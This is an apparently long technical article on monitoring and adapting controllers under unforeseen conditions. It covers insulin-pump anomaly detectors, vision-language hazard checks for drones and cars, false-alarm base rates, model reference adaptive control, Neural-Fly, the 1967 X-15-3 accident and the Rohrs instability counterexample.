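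The monitor uses a standard model of how insulin in the blood and in the tissues affects glucose. Only glucose can be measured, so the monitor estimates the model's coefficients by training a neural network on recent data. The network has one cell for each variable and a connection wherever the equations contain a term. The monitor's score depends on the largest relative deviation of any coefficient from its normal value.

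In a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, normal runs gave the score an interval of −0.022 to 0.038. Nine runs with blockages, four of which also had an invented meal, scored between 0.27 and 0.53, so the monitor flagged all nine. It did so while glucose still met the safety requirement of staying above 70 mg/dL. The main attraction of the approach is that it warned earlier than an alarm on glucose alone would have.

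There is much less evidence on false alarms. Maity and colleagues aimed for 95% confidence but calibrated on six normal runs, and the conformal formula needs at least 19 for that level. This shortfall hardly affects the nine detections, because the blockages scored so far outside the interval. It would matter with real patients, whose response to insulin varies with exercise and illness even when the pump works.

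Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) moved on to patient data and unannounced meals in *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*. Designers have long known that patients forget to announce meals, so these meals are closer to a known unknown. They converted glucose and insulin readings into images and trained a classifier for each patient. Only five patients had enough suitable data. Together they had eaten 55 snacks, which yielded 1,555 images with a meal and as many without. Images from the same snack probably resemble one another, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of images.

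### Blind spots

A monitor cannot distinguish two situations that give it identical measurements. If the situations require different actions, Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this a blind spot. In their example, a driving simulator contains no emergency vehicles, and the policy trained in it represents an ambulance the same way as a large white car. The policy should pull over for the ambulance but not for the white car. More simulation or retraining on the same representation would not help, because the policy would still pull over for both vehicles or for neither.

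One proposed approach uses an oracle, such as a person who knows the right action, to learn where a policy's blind spots are. The oracle either demonstrates the task or corrects the policy as it acts, and each intervention labels an observation as safe or unsafe for the policy's chosen action. The labels often conflict because different real situations can produce the same observation. An algorithm estimates how noisy the labels are and combines them, and a classifier then predicts how likely each observation is to be a blind spot. A high probability triggers a request for help.

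This worked better than simpler methods in two games. Corrections were informative because they referred directly to the policy's actions, whereas demonstrations sometimes did not reveal important errors. The method assumes that blind spots correlate with something the policy can observe, as they would if most ambulances were large and white. The classifier can also learn only about the kinds of situations that the oracle encounters during the trial period. If the measurements contain no clue, the designer has to add a sensor or an action that produces one, such as a road thermometer or a brake test.

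### Does the scene make sense?

A drone can land on a burning roof even when its motion model predicts the landing correctly, and its position estimate may also be excellent. Language models and vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can use general knowledge to identify the problem even if the drone's own data contain no burning roofs. However, they can take seconds to answer, which is a weakness in a monitor.

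Sinha and colleagues combined a fast check with a slow one. In the fast check, an object detector describes the camera image in words, a small language model turns the description into an embedding, and the novelty score compares it with those from past flights. This check took about 0.05 s on the drone's computer. An alarm starts the slow check, in which a large language model reads a description of the scene and decides whether to continue or carry out a prepared manoeuvre, such as landing in a field. Meanwhile, the drone follows a path from which it can still reach the available landing areas, which usually means slowing down.

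The drone reached the landing area that the language model chose in all 500 simulated scenarios, compared with 23% for a planner that ignored the model's delay. The simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 s, but in measurements GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning took 18.88 s on average. In that time, a drone flying at the simulation's average speed of 2.5 m/s covers 47 m. Today's models are more capable than these, which date from 2024 or earlier, but long reasoning still takes time.

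Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, avoid the wait by doing the slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. During normal operation, large models suggest landing places and list about ten broad types of danger, such as "near human" or "high temperature". In an emergency, a small model only has to check how closely a place's description matches each type, which takes 0.011 s. Planning a path takes another 1.28 s. The approach assumes that most dangers, however unusual in detail, belong to a few general types. In one test with a walking robot in a room under construction, the monitor used the list to accept a ladder but flag a person standing on one.

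Published error rates come from very different tests:

| Work | Test material | Hazards or anomalies caught | False alarms | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, slow check with GPT-4 | Written scenes for an air taxi | 89% | 10% | 18.9 s |
| Ganai and colleagues, best embedding model | Real data from a walking robot | 82% | 2% | 0.011 s |
| *Foundation models on the bridge* | Ship images with edited-in hazards | 100% | about 4% | 1–2 s |
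| Runwal and colleagues | Clips from a UK driving theory test | 77% | 47% | 0.5 s |
| Adejumo and colleagues | Generated driving videos | 77% | 12% | 47 s |

The evidence for the low false alarm rates has limits. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a study of ships, describes its own test as small. Ganai and colleagues tried several embedding models, and the one that did best in a simulated boat test caught 97% of dangers there but only 59% with the walking robot. An engineer choosing a model before deployment therefore can't count on the best figure.

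To run such a model in a car, Runwal and colleagues cut the time per image from about 25 s to 0.5 s by speeding up the computation and lowering numerical precision. One 4-bit version went too far, running slightly faster but catching only 11% of the hazards in video. Their safety goals were to catch at least 90% of hazards and for at least 80% of alarms to be correct, but their best versions met neither goal on video.

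An unusual scene doesn't always call for unusual behaviour. For example, a car should drive past a billboard that shows a stop sign. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, therefore judge the car's action together with the scene. A vision-language model determines what the car should do from the start of a clip, and the monitor compares this with what the car did. It caught 77% of the wrong actions, compared with 54% for a single check of the whole video, but raised slightly more false alarms. In a variant of the test with almost the same overall accuracy, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture of a stop sign, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. Failures to react, such as driving over a charged fire hose, are generally more dangerous than needless reactions.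 The method takes 47 s per clip, so it is better suited to reviewing recorded drives than to intervening during a drive.

Robotaxi companies already use a similar division of labour. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a vision-language model for rare scenes. If a vehicle is burning on an otherwise clear road, the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. A separate layer checks the planned path. Waymo's account gives no error rates or delays for the vision-language model.

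### When most alarms are false

Even a much more accurate monitor would mostly raise false alarms, because truly novel situations are rare. Suppose a monitor checks one window of data per second, and one window in 100,000 is novel. The monitor catches 95% of novel windows and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of normal ones. In 100,000 windows, it raises

1 × 0.95 = 0.95 correct alarms and 99,999 × 0.001 ≈ 100 false ones.

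About one alarm in 106 is correct. The car would drive for 28 hours between novel events, with a false alarm every 17 minutes.

Test results can hide this effect, because researchers include many more anomalies than occur in practice. In Runwal and colleagues' test with still images of roads, 83% of the alarms were correct. But 79% of the images showed damage, so a monitor that always sounded the alarm would have been right 79% of the time. If one video window in 100,000 contained a hazard, their error rates on video would make about one alarm in 60,000 correct. Unknown unknowns add a further difficulty, because nobody knows how rare they are.

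A rare correct alarm can still justify a response if the response is cheap. Let p be the probability that an alarm is correct, H the harm that the response prevents if it is, and C the cost of responding needlessly. Responding is worthwhile if

pH > (1 − p)C.

With p = 1/106, the harm prevented by a necessary response must be more than 105 times the harm caused by a needless one. Easing off the accelerator for a few seconds easily meets this condition when the alternative may be a collision. An emergency stop in fast traffic may not, because the stop itself can cause a crash. Shutting down an insulin pump at every alarm from its monitor would not meet it either. Ignoring all alarms is also unsafe, and one robotaxi detected flood water and drove on.

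It is better for the first alarm to trigger a mild response that also gains time or information, as the slowing drone does, and for drastic action to wait for stronger evidence. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-4, used as a slow check, confirmed 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. If every alarm started a check with this accuracy, and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, only about one confirmed alarm in 13 would be correct, though this would still be a large improvement.

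Runwal and colleagues suggest acting only after several alarms in a row. If errors in successive windows were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would make about 90% of the resulting detections correct and catch 90% of novel events that last through both windows. Real errors are rarely independent, because a shadow that looks like an obstacle in one window usually looks like one in the next. Waiting also delays braking, and at 20 m/s the car travels another 20 m for every extra one-second window.

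## Adapting during operation

An alarm indicates that something has changed, but to continue its task the controller must also determine how the plant now behaves. A policy with memory infers this from past inputs while its weights stay fixed. Adaptive control instead updates the controller's parameters in response to measurements during operation.

The engineer has to decide which parameters may change. The options range from a single physical quantity, such as λ (the share of the brake command that reaches the road), to every weight of a neural network. Intermediate options include learning a correction to a fixed controller or model, and adapting only the last layer of a network. Adjusting more parameters can let the controller adapt to more kinds of unforeseen situations, but it usually takes more data and makes the controller's behaviour harder to predict.

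### Estimating the strength of the brakes

Let u be the commanded deceleration, y the measured one and λ̂ the controller's estimate of λ. The controller expects a deceleration of λ̂u, so its prediction error is y − λ̂u. After each time step it sets

λ̂ ← λ̂ + γu(y − λ̂u)

where γ controls the size of the correction. If the brakes obey y = λu exactly, each update multiplies the error λ̂ − λ by 1 − γu².

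With u = 2 m/s² and γ = 0.1, this factor is 0.6. Suppose the car is on ice, where λ = 0.25, and the estimate λ̂ starts at 1. The estimate then falls to 0.70, 0.52, 0.41, 0.35 and 0.31 over five updates. At ten updates a second, this takes half a second, during which the car travels about 10 m.

An estimate of 0.31 is still too high for last-moment braking. It implies a stopping distance of 108 m from 20 m/s, but the car needs 133 m. Because the estimate approaches the true value from above, it overstates the car's braking ability the whole time. Starting from a pessimistic 0.2 would put the errors on the safe side, though the car would then be somewhat more cautious than necessary on dry roads.

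Noise limits how fast the estimate can safely change. If the measured deceleration has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², the estimate keeps fluctuating by about 0.13, half its true value on ice. A smaller γ would reduce the fluctuation but slow the learning. A larger γu² can also make the update unstable. Under full braking, with u = 6, each update multiplies the error by −2.6, so the error grows.

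Because λ̂ is the only number the controller adjusts, an engineer can check in advance what the car does for every value of it. But the update treats every discrepancy as caused by the brakes, so λ̂ also changes when the car is going downhill or the speed sensor sticks.

### Model reference adaptive control

A controller can also adjust its gains directly, without estimating the plant. The classic method is model reference adaptive control, which grew out of work on aircraft autopilots in the 1950s. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) reports that an early update rule from MIT could make the plant unstable. The first designs that included a stability argument followed in 1966, according to *Adaptive Control* (2024).

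The argument is short for a plant with one state. Let x be a car's speed and u a command to drive or brake:

dx/dt = ax + bu

Here a describes drag and b how strongly the command acts. The engineer knows neither number, but can write down a reference model of how the speed should follow a set speed r:

dx_m/dt = a_m x_m + b_m r, with a_m < 0

The controller is u = θx + kr, with adjustable gains θ and k. Ideal gains θ* and k* would satisfy a + bθ* = a_m and bk* = b_m, and the car would then respond exactly like the model. With other gains, the tracking error e = x − x_m obeys

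de/dt = a_m e + b[(θ − θ*)x + (k − k*)r]

The update law is

dθ/dt = −γ sign(b) e x and dk/dt = −γ sign(b) e r

If the car is faster than the model and b is positive, for example, both gains fall and the car pushes less hard.

To show that this works, the engineer looks for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like stored energy and never increases. Here it combines the tracking error with the errors in the gains:

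V = ½e² + (|b|/2γ)[(θ − θ*)² + (k − k*)²]

Differentiating V and inserting the equations above gives

dV/dt = a_m e² + be[(θ − θ*)x + (k − k*)r] − |b| sign(b) e[(θ − θ*)x + (k − k*)r]

Since |b| sign(b) = b, the last two terms cancel, which is the reason for choosing this update law. This leaves dV/dt = a_m e², which is never positive. V therefore cannot grow, so the tracking error and both gains stay bounded. Since V also cannot fall below zero, the integral of e² over all time is at most V(0)/|a_m|. Because all the signals are bounded, e cannot change arbitrarily fast, and since the integral of e² is finite, e must shrink to zero.

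The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The plant has exactly this linear first-order form, without disturbances, delays or unmodelled dynamics.
- The numbers a and b are constant, b is not zero, and the engineer knows its sign.
- The sensor measures x without error.
- The actuator can deliver any command u.
- The set speed r is bounded, and the gains change continuously rather than in steps.

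The ice violates the assumption about the actuator because the brakes accept a command of at most 6 m/s², of which only 1.5 m/s² reaches the road, and no update can change that. If a fault reversed the effect of the command, the assumed sign of b would be wrong. The terms would then add up instead of cancelling, and the gains could move in the wrong direction.

Even where the assumptions hold, the error can be large before it shrinks. In an example with a = 0, a_m = −1, b_m = 1 and γ = 1, the gains start at their ideal values for b = 1 and the tracking error starts at zero. If b then drops to 0.25, the argument limits the error to 2.1 m/s; if b drops to 0.01, the limit is 14 m/s. An engineer who can bound b in advance can compute this limit, but then the change is a known unknown. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, add that adaptive control requires the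 form of the uncertainty to be known and tends to overfit to the latest observations.

### Learning a correction to the model

Where nobody can say which parameter has changed, the controller can learn whatever its model gets wrong. It keeps a fixed model f and adds a correction g:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + g(x(k), u(k), t) + w(k)

Each time step gives one sample of g, the residual between measurement and prediction. A monitor can use the same residual to raise an alarm. *Gaussian Process-Augmented Model Predictive Contouring Control for 6-DoF Trajectory Tracking* (2026) collects such samples for an underwater vehicle.

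A common way to learn g is a Gaussian process. It predicts the correction in a new situation from the corrections in similar recorded ones, and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, which grows with distance from the data. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) uses the method because it needs only a handful of data points. The method's drawback is computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of data points.

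Bartels, Lahr and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Online Learning for Model Predictive Control using a Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Process*, kept the computation time constant by summarising all past data in 80 representative points. They tested this on a miniature race car with model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead at every step and carries out only the first action. The controller ran 30 times a second. After 15 s, a changing offset of up to 0.15 radians (about 9°) disturbed the steering. The car swerved on the straights and lost time without the learned correction, but its lap times hardly changed with it.

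A simpler version that kept only the latest 400 data points, about 13 s of driving, did about as well. A correction that did not account for time gave inconsistent predictions, because it could not separate old from new behaviour at the same speed and steering angle. The test favoured the method, since the offset left the full range of steering available. Bartels and colleagues leave guarantees for the whole control loop to future work.

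Such a correction behaves fairly predictably far from its data. In this design it fades to zero and the controller falls back on f, which isn't necessarily safe. On ice, a controller with data only from light braking might again predict dry-road deceleration from full braking. The wide uncertainty would at least signal the risk, and the planner can respond with larger safety margins.

### Neural-Fly and last-layer adaptation

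A Gaussian process learns the correction during operation from little more than a general assumption of smoothness. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, instead learned beforehand what wind does to a drone, and left only a few numbers to adapt in flight. They write the unmodelled force as

force ≈ φ(x) a

where the network φ turns the drone's state into features and a is a list of 12 coefficients. The features are the same in every wind, and the coefficients depend on the wind. Adapting a amounts to adapting the last layer of a network.

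The training data were 12 minutes of flight, two in each of six steady winds of up to 6.1 m/s. The training program repeatedly fits the coefficients a to one batch of data from a single wind, then improves φ on another batch from the same wind. It also trains a second network to predict the wind from the features, and trains φ to make those predictions fail. This pushes the information about the wind into the coefficients.

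In flight, the controller subtracts the estimated force φâ from its command and updates the coefficients by

dâ/dt = −ρâ + PφᵀR⁻¹(y − φâ) + Pφᵀs

where y is the measured unmodelled force, s combines the errors in position and velocity, ρ and R are tuning gains, and P adjusts the learning rate automatically. The middle term is the brake update with φ in place of u. The last term responds to tracking error, as in model reference adaptive control. The first pulls the coefficients back towards zero, which keeps them under control when the flight provides little information. A credit-card-sized computer on the drone ran all this 50 times a second.

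The drone flew a figure-of-eight in a wind tunnel. The table gives its mean position error in centimetres. INDI and L1 are established methods that estimate the missing force directly from the drone's motion.

| Wind (m/s) | Non-adaptive controller | Better of INDI and L1 | Same update without learned features | Features from another drone | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
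| 4.2 | 9.9 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 | 14.7 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 | 21.6 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| 6.1 to 10.9, varying | 28.2 | 10.3 | 12.1 | 8.0 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly was the most accurate in every wind, including winds stronger than any in training. Its lead over the better established method was around 30% in most conditions but shrank to 14% at 12.1 m/s, twice the strongest training wind. Methods like INDI make no assumption about the form of the force they estimate, but their estimates lag behind it. Learned features reduce this lag as long as they still describe the situation.

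The same limit appears in the stability theorem, which proves that the position error shrinks exponentially to within a certain radius. That radius depends on the measurement noise, the size of the coefficients, how fast the wind changes, and d, the part of the force that no choice of coefficients can reproduce. d may be small for a new wind but could be large for a broken propeller, because the twelve minutes of windy flight include no such failure. In that case, nobody can compute the radius in advance.

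*Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) criticises adaptive control for failing on disturbances that its fixed features cannot represent, and uses more general, randomly generated features instead. O'Connell and colleagues had already objected that although enough random features can represent any force, many are irrelevant and slow adaptation.

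Adapting only the last layer keeps the output linear in the adapted weights, so the terms in the Lyapunov argument can still cancel. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that convergence becomes very difficult to prove once the hidden layers adapt too. *Actuator-Lag-Aligned Composite Learning for Adaptive Quadrotor Control Under a Rotor-Command Activity Budget* (2026) builds on this kind of last-layer update by combining it with reference models.

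### Retraining the policy

In 2022, O'Connell and colleagues considered it impossible to adapt a whole network on board as fast as a drone's control loop runs. In *Learning on the Fly*, Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025) instead make slower updates on a desktop computer on the ground. Every 3 s, small networks learn the gap between measured and predicted acceleration from the last few seconds of flight. Every 5 s, they train the policy further in a simulator that accounts for this gap. This training covers 15 minutes of simulated flight in about 1.5 s, because the simulator can calculate how each of the policy's weights affects the reward.

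In simulated tests with a constant disturbance, the unadapted policy hovered 1.23 m from its target, and retraining reduced this to 0.11 m. A second policy, which had trained on disturbances up to half as strong and could estimate them in flight, hovered 0.23 m from the target and crashed when it had to follow a path. It did better than the retrained policy on disturbances within its training range, where it followed a circle with an error of 0.04 m, compared with 0.14 m for the retrained policy.

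Real drones carrying extra weight in a fan's wind needed two or three updates to adapt, which took 10 to 15 s. A drone near a wall may hit it before then. Errors in the learned gap between model and reality can also make the policy worse, and the next data then come from that policy's flights. Tests support the method, but it has no theorem like Neural-Fly's.

A low-rank correction keeps a layer's original weights W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, W = W₀ + BA. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the smallest such correction has 1,024 adjustable numbers, compared with 262,144 in the full weight matrix. In Pan and colleagues' hovering test, low-rank corrections did almost as well as full retraining. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) adapted 100 numbers, about 1% of the weights, in a network that predicts a quadrotor's motion. With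 a payload that added 35% to the drone's mass, the adaptation reduced tracking errors by 21% and 26% on two paths.

Reinforcement learning on the physical plant needs no corrected simulator, but it takes longer. *Physical AI* cites 25 to 50 minutes for assembly and similar tasks, and an hour for a four-legged robot to learn to walk. Training can also make a working policy worse. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) studied this in more than 100 runs with a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a race car. The algorithm trains a critic, which predicts future rewards, and an actor, which learns to choose actions the critic rates highly. A critic trained in simulation overrates some actions on the real robot. The actor then learns to choose those actions, which lead to states where the critic is even less accurate.

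The remedy was to keep earlier data and update the actor only once for every 20 updates of the critic. If each update removes a tenth of the critic's error, only 12% is left by the time the actor changes. The arm then learned to grasp almost perfectly in about ten minutes. When the actor and critic were updated equally often, none of the three robots improved. People still had to reset the robots and keep them safe.

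Low-rank corrections seem to reduce this risk. In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a deliberately fragile policy for a four-legged robot. While learning to trot, the robot failed an average of 14 times per run when all weights could change, and 7.5 times when a recovery policy could also intervene. With the recovery policy and a low-rank correction instead of full fine-tuning, it did not fail. The results list an average of two failures per run for jumping, although the paper describes a zero failure rate overall. Correcting every layer worked better than correcting only the output layer. This differs from Neural-Fly, probably because Neural-Fly's earlier layers had been trained specifically for last-layer adaptation.

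*Online Reinforcement Learning for Safe Gain Scheduling in Nonlinear Quadrotor Control* (2026) restricts learning much more. The algorithm can only choose gains from a finite list, and the designers have proved that each entry keeps the drone within safe limits. This makes adaptation predictable, but the proof relies on the original model of the drone, which may no longer be valid after an unforeseen change.

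### Safe actions may teach nothing

The brake update does not change λ̂ when u = 0, so cruising alone provides no information about the ice. Gentle braking (u = 1) improves the estimate only slowly, and λ̂ is still 0.69 after five steps.

Control theorists call a signal persistently exciting if it keeps supplying enough information to identify all the unknown parameters. Annaswamy and Fradkov give the condition that for some window length T and some α > 0,

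∫ φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ αI

over every window from t to t + T. Here φ is the list of signals that multiply the unknown parameters, and I is the identity matrix. For the brakes φ is just u, so the squared command has to add up to at least α in every window.

With more than one unknown, the command also has to vary. Suppose the slope of the road adds an unknown deceleration c, so that y = λu + c. If a steady command of 2 m/s² produces a deceleration of 0.5 m/s², the road could be level and icy, with λ = 0.25 and c = 0, or dry with a 15% descent, with λ = 1 and c = −1.5. Under full braking, the car would slow at 1.5 m/s² on the ice but at 4.5 m/s² on the hill. The response to a second command of a different strength would distinguish the two cases.

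A controller can track well without learning its ideal gains. The stability argument for model reference adaptive control shows that the tracking error goes to zero, but not that the gains reach their ideal values. In cruise control, for example, many pairs of gains give the same command at a constant set speed. For the gains to converge to their ideal values, the set speed has to vary enough, or be "sufficiently rich" in the words of *Memory-Based Data-Driven MRAC Architecture Ensuring Parameter Convergence* (2016). Annaswamy and Fradkov see an advantage here, because the plant can behave well before learning is complete. But this also means that hours of good cruising are little evidence that the controller has learned what it needs for an emergency stop.

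A controller's actions should both steer the plant and reveal how it behaves, but these aims compete. The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict as dual control around 1960. For example, testing the brakes at 2 m/s² for half a second on a dry road slows a car by 1 m/s, which the driver behind may not expect. Braking harder would reveal more about the tyres' grip but could start a skid. Similarly, it would be dangerous for an insulin pump to give a test dose to a patient whose glucose is already low.

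Recent methods use the uncertainty of a Gaussian process to choose tests. *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Residual Dynamics for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) uses the predicted correction to plan a vehicle's path and the uncertainty to find informative actions. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* also encourages informative actions, but only where the plant should stay safe if the true correction lies within a set number of standard deviations of the prediction. After an unforeseen change, the model's predictions may be wrong despite low uncertainty, like those of an ensemble trained only on dry roads, so a test on ice could look both safe and unnecessary.

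## Keeping adaptation from destabilising the plant

Each brake update multiplies the error in λ̂ by 0.6 when the command is 2 m/s², but by −2.6 in an emergency stop at 6 m/s². If λ̂ starts at 1 in such a stop on ice, it jumps to −1.7, then 5.3, then −12.9 within 0.3 s. A negative λ̂ implies that braking speeds the car up, so a controller that relied on it might release the brakes.

Engineers prevent this by normalising the update, which means dividing the correction by the size of the signal:

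λ̂ ← λ̂ + μu(y − λ̂u) / (1 + u²)

The error factor is now 1 − μu²/(1 + u²), which stays between 1 − μ and 1 for every command. With μ = 0.5, the factor is still 0.6 at 2 m/s², and it is 0.51 at 6 m/s². Five updates during emergency braking on ice bring the estimate from 1 to 0.28, close to the true value of 0.25.

Normalisation limits the size of each step, but the step can still go in the wrong direction. If the speed sensor sticks during an emergency stop on a dry road, the measured deceleration is zero, and five updates bring λ̂ down to 0.04. The greater danger is that a wrong estimate changes the commands, which change the measurements, which then make the estimate worse. Something similar happened on a research aircraft in 1967.

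### The X-15-3 and its self-adjusting gains

The X-15 was a rocket plane that could fly at six times the speed of sound and climb above 100 km. The pressure of the oncoming air varied between almost zero and about 90 kPa, so the same movement of a control surface could have a strong effect or none. The third aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96.

The MH-96 compared the rotation rate the pilot commanded with the measured rate, multiplied the difference by a gain, and moved the control surfaces accordingly. A higher gain makes an aircraft follow commands more closely, but above a critical value the control loop starts to oscillate. The MH-96 was meant to keep the gain close to this value, which changed constantly during a flight. To do so, it isolated the part of its own command signal in the frequency range where instability would begin. It lowered the gain if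 the amplitude of this part exceeded a threshold and raised it otherwise.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers 65 flights with the MH-96 adaptive control system. The designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data, and the aircraft responded in nearly the same way in almost all conditions. The MH-96 helped most during re-entry, when its high gain damped oscillations before the air became dense. The two X-15s with fixed gains were usually still oscillating at that point. Engineers also changed the simulated aircraft until nobody could fly it unaided, and it still handled acceptably with the MH-96.

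Pilots rated the adaptive and fixed-gain aircraft about equally in denser air. In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, Thompson and Welsh (1970) therefore questioned whether operational aircraft needed adaptive control.

The gain was also away from its critical value most of the time. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements all contained some of the frequencies that the filter let through, so they lowered the gain needlessly. Large, slow signals saturated the electronics, so the filter could not detect any real oscillation and the gain kept rising. On two flights this made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll, because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and pitch was using all of their available movement.

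### The flight of 15 November 1967

About a minute after Major Michael Adams began his last flight, the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod started arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, fault NASA's management for not requiring environmental tests of such equipment. Thompson and Welsh reconstruct what followed:

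1. The electrical noise lowered the gains. In the atmosphere this would hardly have mattered, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain.
2. At high altitude, small rockets had to take over from the control surfaces. The MH-96 switched them on when the average gain rose above 90% and off when it fell below 60%. With the gains down, the rockets were off for most of the time above the atmosphere, and nothing in the cockpit indicated this.
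3. Adams switched to manual rocket control. He apparently misread his attitude display, which had two modes, and turned the aircraft until it was flying sideways. At about 73 km it went into a spin.
4. During the spin, large commands and rotation rates hid the signals that would normally have lowered the gains, which rose to their maximum.
5. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 37 km. The gains should now have fallen as the air became denser, but the pitch gain stayed high and the tail surfaces swung back and forth at their maximum speed of 26° per second. Adams no longer had effective control of pitch or roll, and the aircraft broke up at about 18 km.

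Thompson and Welsh held adaptation partly to blame. Separate surfaces for pitch and roll, for example, would have prevented the final loss of control. But they wrote that "the adaptive feature cannot be absolved", because in theory it should have coped with practical compromises such as sharing surfaces between pitch and roll. The MH-96 worked as designed, but its designers had not considered this combination of events.

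NASA re-examined the X-15 accident decades later. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only flight accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) focuses on failures of the electrical power, flight control and instruments, which also affected the pilot's decisions.

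Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing precipitated the accident, and that the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared. Instead, a minute before Adams reported the spin, ground control told him that his heading looked good. Barshi and colleagues still attribute the destruction of the aircraft to control-surface oscillations "induced by the AFCS", the MH-96 adaptive flight control system. The oscillations would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he took manual control, as the procedure required.

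The adaptive controller therefore contributed to the accident but did not start it. Its low gains kept the rockets off before the spin, and its high gain sustained the oscillation afterwards.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have coped with the electrical disturbance, which they represented as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. With a reconstruction of the X-15's MH-96 controller, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15° off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and fell in a spin.

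Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a conventional controller, designed for ten points along the flight path, and added an adaptive correction. The adaptation accounted for how far the surfaces could move and kept its own parameters bounded. This controller completed the flight almost as well as in an undamaged aircraft, although the weakened surface was effectively limited to ±6°. They concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with it.

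Their simulation shows that the new controller tolerates a weakened surface better than the MH-96 did, but not that it would have saved Adams. The new controller's equations explicitly allow for a loss of effectiveness, so the simulated fault was a known unknown for it. The model also left out the misread display and the small rockets, whose absence was central to the real accident. Their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), more modestly describes the work as examining "how and what if" scenarios.

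### The Rohrs counterexample

The MH-96 had no stability proof. By 1980 theorists had proved several adaptive controllers stable, using arguments like the Lyapunov argument for model reference adaptive control. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that small departures from the proofs' assumptions could make these controllers unstable.

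In their example, the designer assumes that the plant obeys dy/dt = −y + 2u. Engineers write this as 2/(s + 1), where s stands for differentiation with respect to time. The real plant also has a short lag between the command and its effect, such as a slow actuator might cause:

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The lag lasts only about a tenth of a second and looks harmless. The reference model is 3/(s + 3), which responds three times as fast as the assumed plant. The controller is u = k_y y + k_r r, where r is the set value, and its gains start at k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14.

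The loop is stable for every negative k_y with the assumed plant, but with the real plant it becomes unstable when k_y falls below about −17. It then oscillates at 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second). At this frequency the plant responds half a cycle late, so feedback that should oppose an oscillation reinforces it.

Rohrs and colleagues simulated the controller with different set values and with disturbances added to the measured output:

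| Set value r | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | Constant 3 | Output seems to settle, then becomes unstable |

A designer could avoid the first failure by keeping fast oscillations out of the set value. The last two are more worrying because nobody can choose the disturbances. In both runs, the output looked acceptable for minutes while k_y slowly grew more negative, an effect called parameter drift.

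The drift in the last run is simple enough to calculate. With r = 0 the reference model's output is also zero, so the tracking error e equals the measured output. The update law for k_y, which multiplies these two signals, becomes

dk_y/dt = −e²

Since a square is never negative, k_y can only fall. The disturbance leaves an error of about e = 3/(1 − 2k_y), which shrinks as k_y falls but never reaches zero. By this calculation, k_y passes −17 after about 800 s. A disturbance a tenth as large would take a hundred times as long, or about 22 hours, so a 20-hour test would end before the failure.

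In an earlier report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not be used with confidence in practical designs. The 1985 version limits this conclusion to the algorithms in their published form, applied to plants with unmodelled dynamics. It also suggests using them only where a backup controller or another safety net can guarantee stability.

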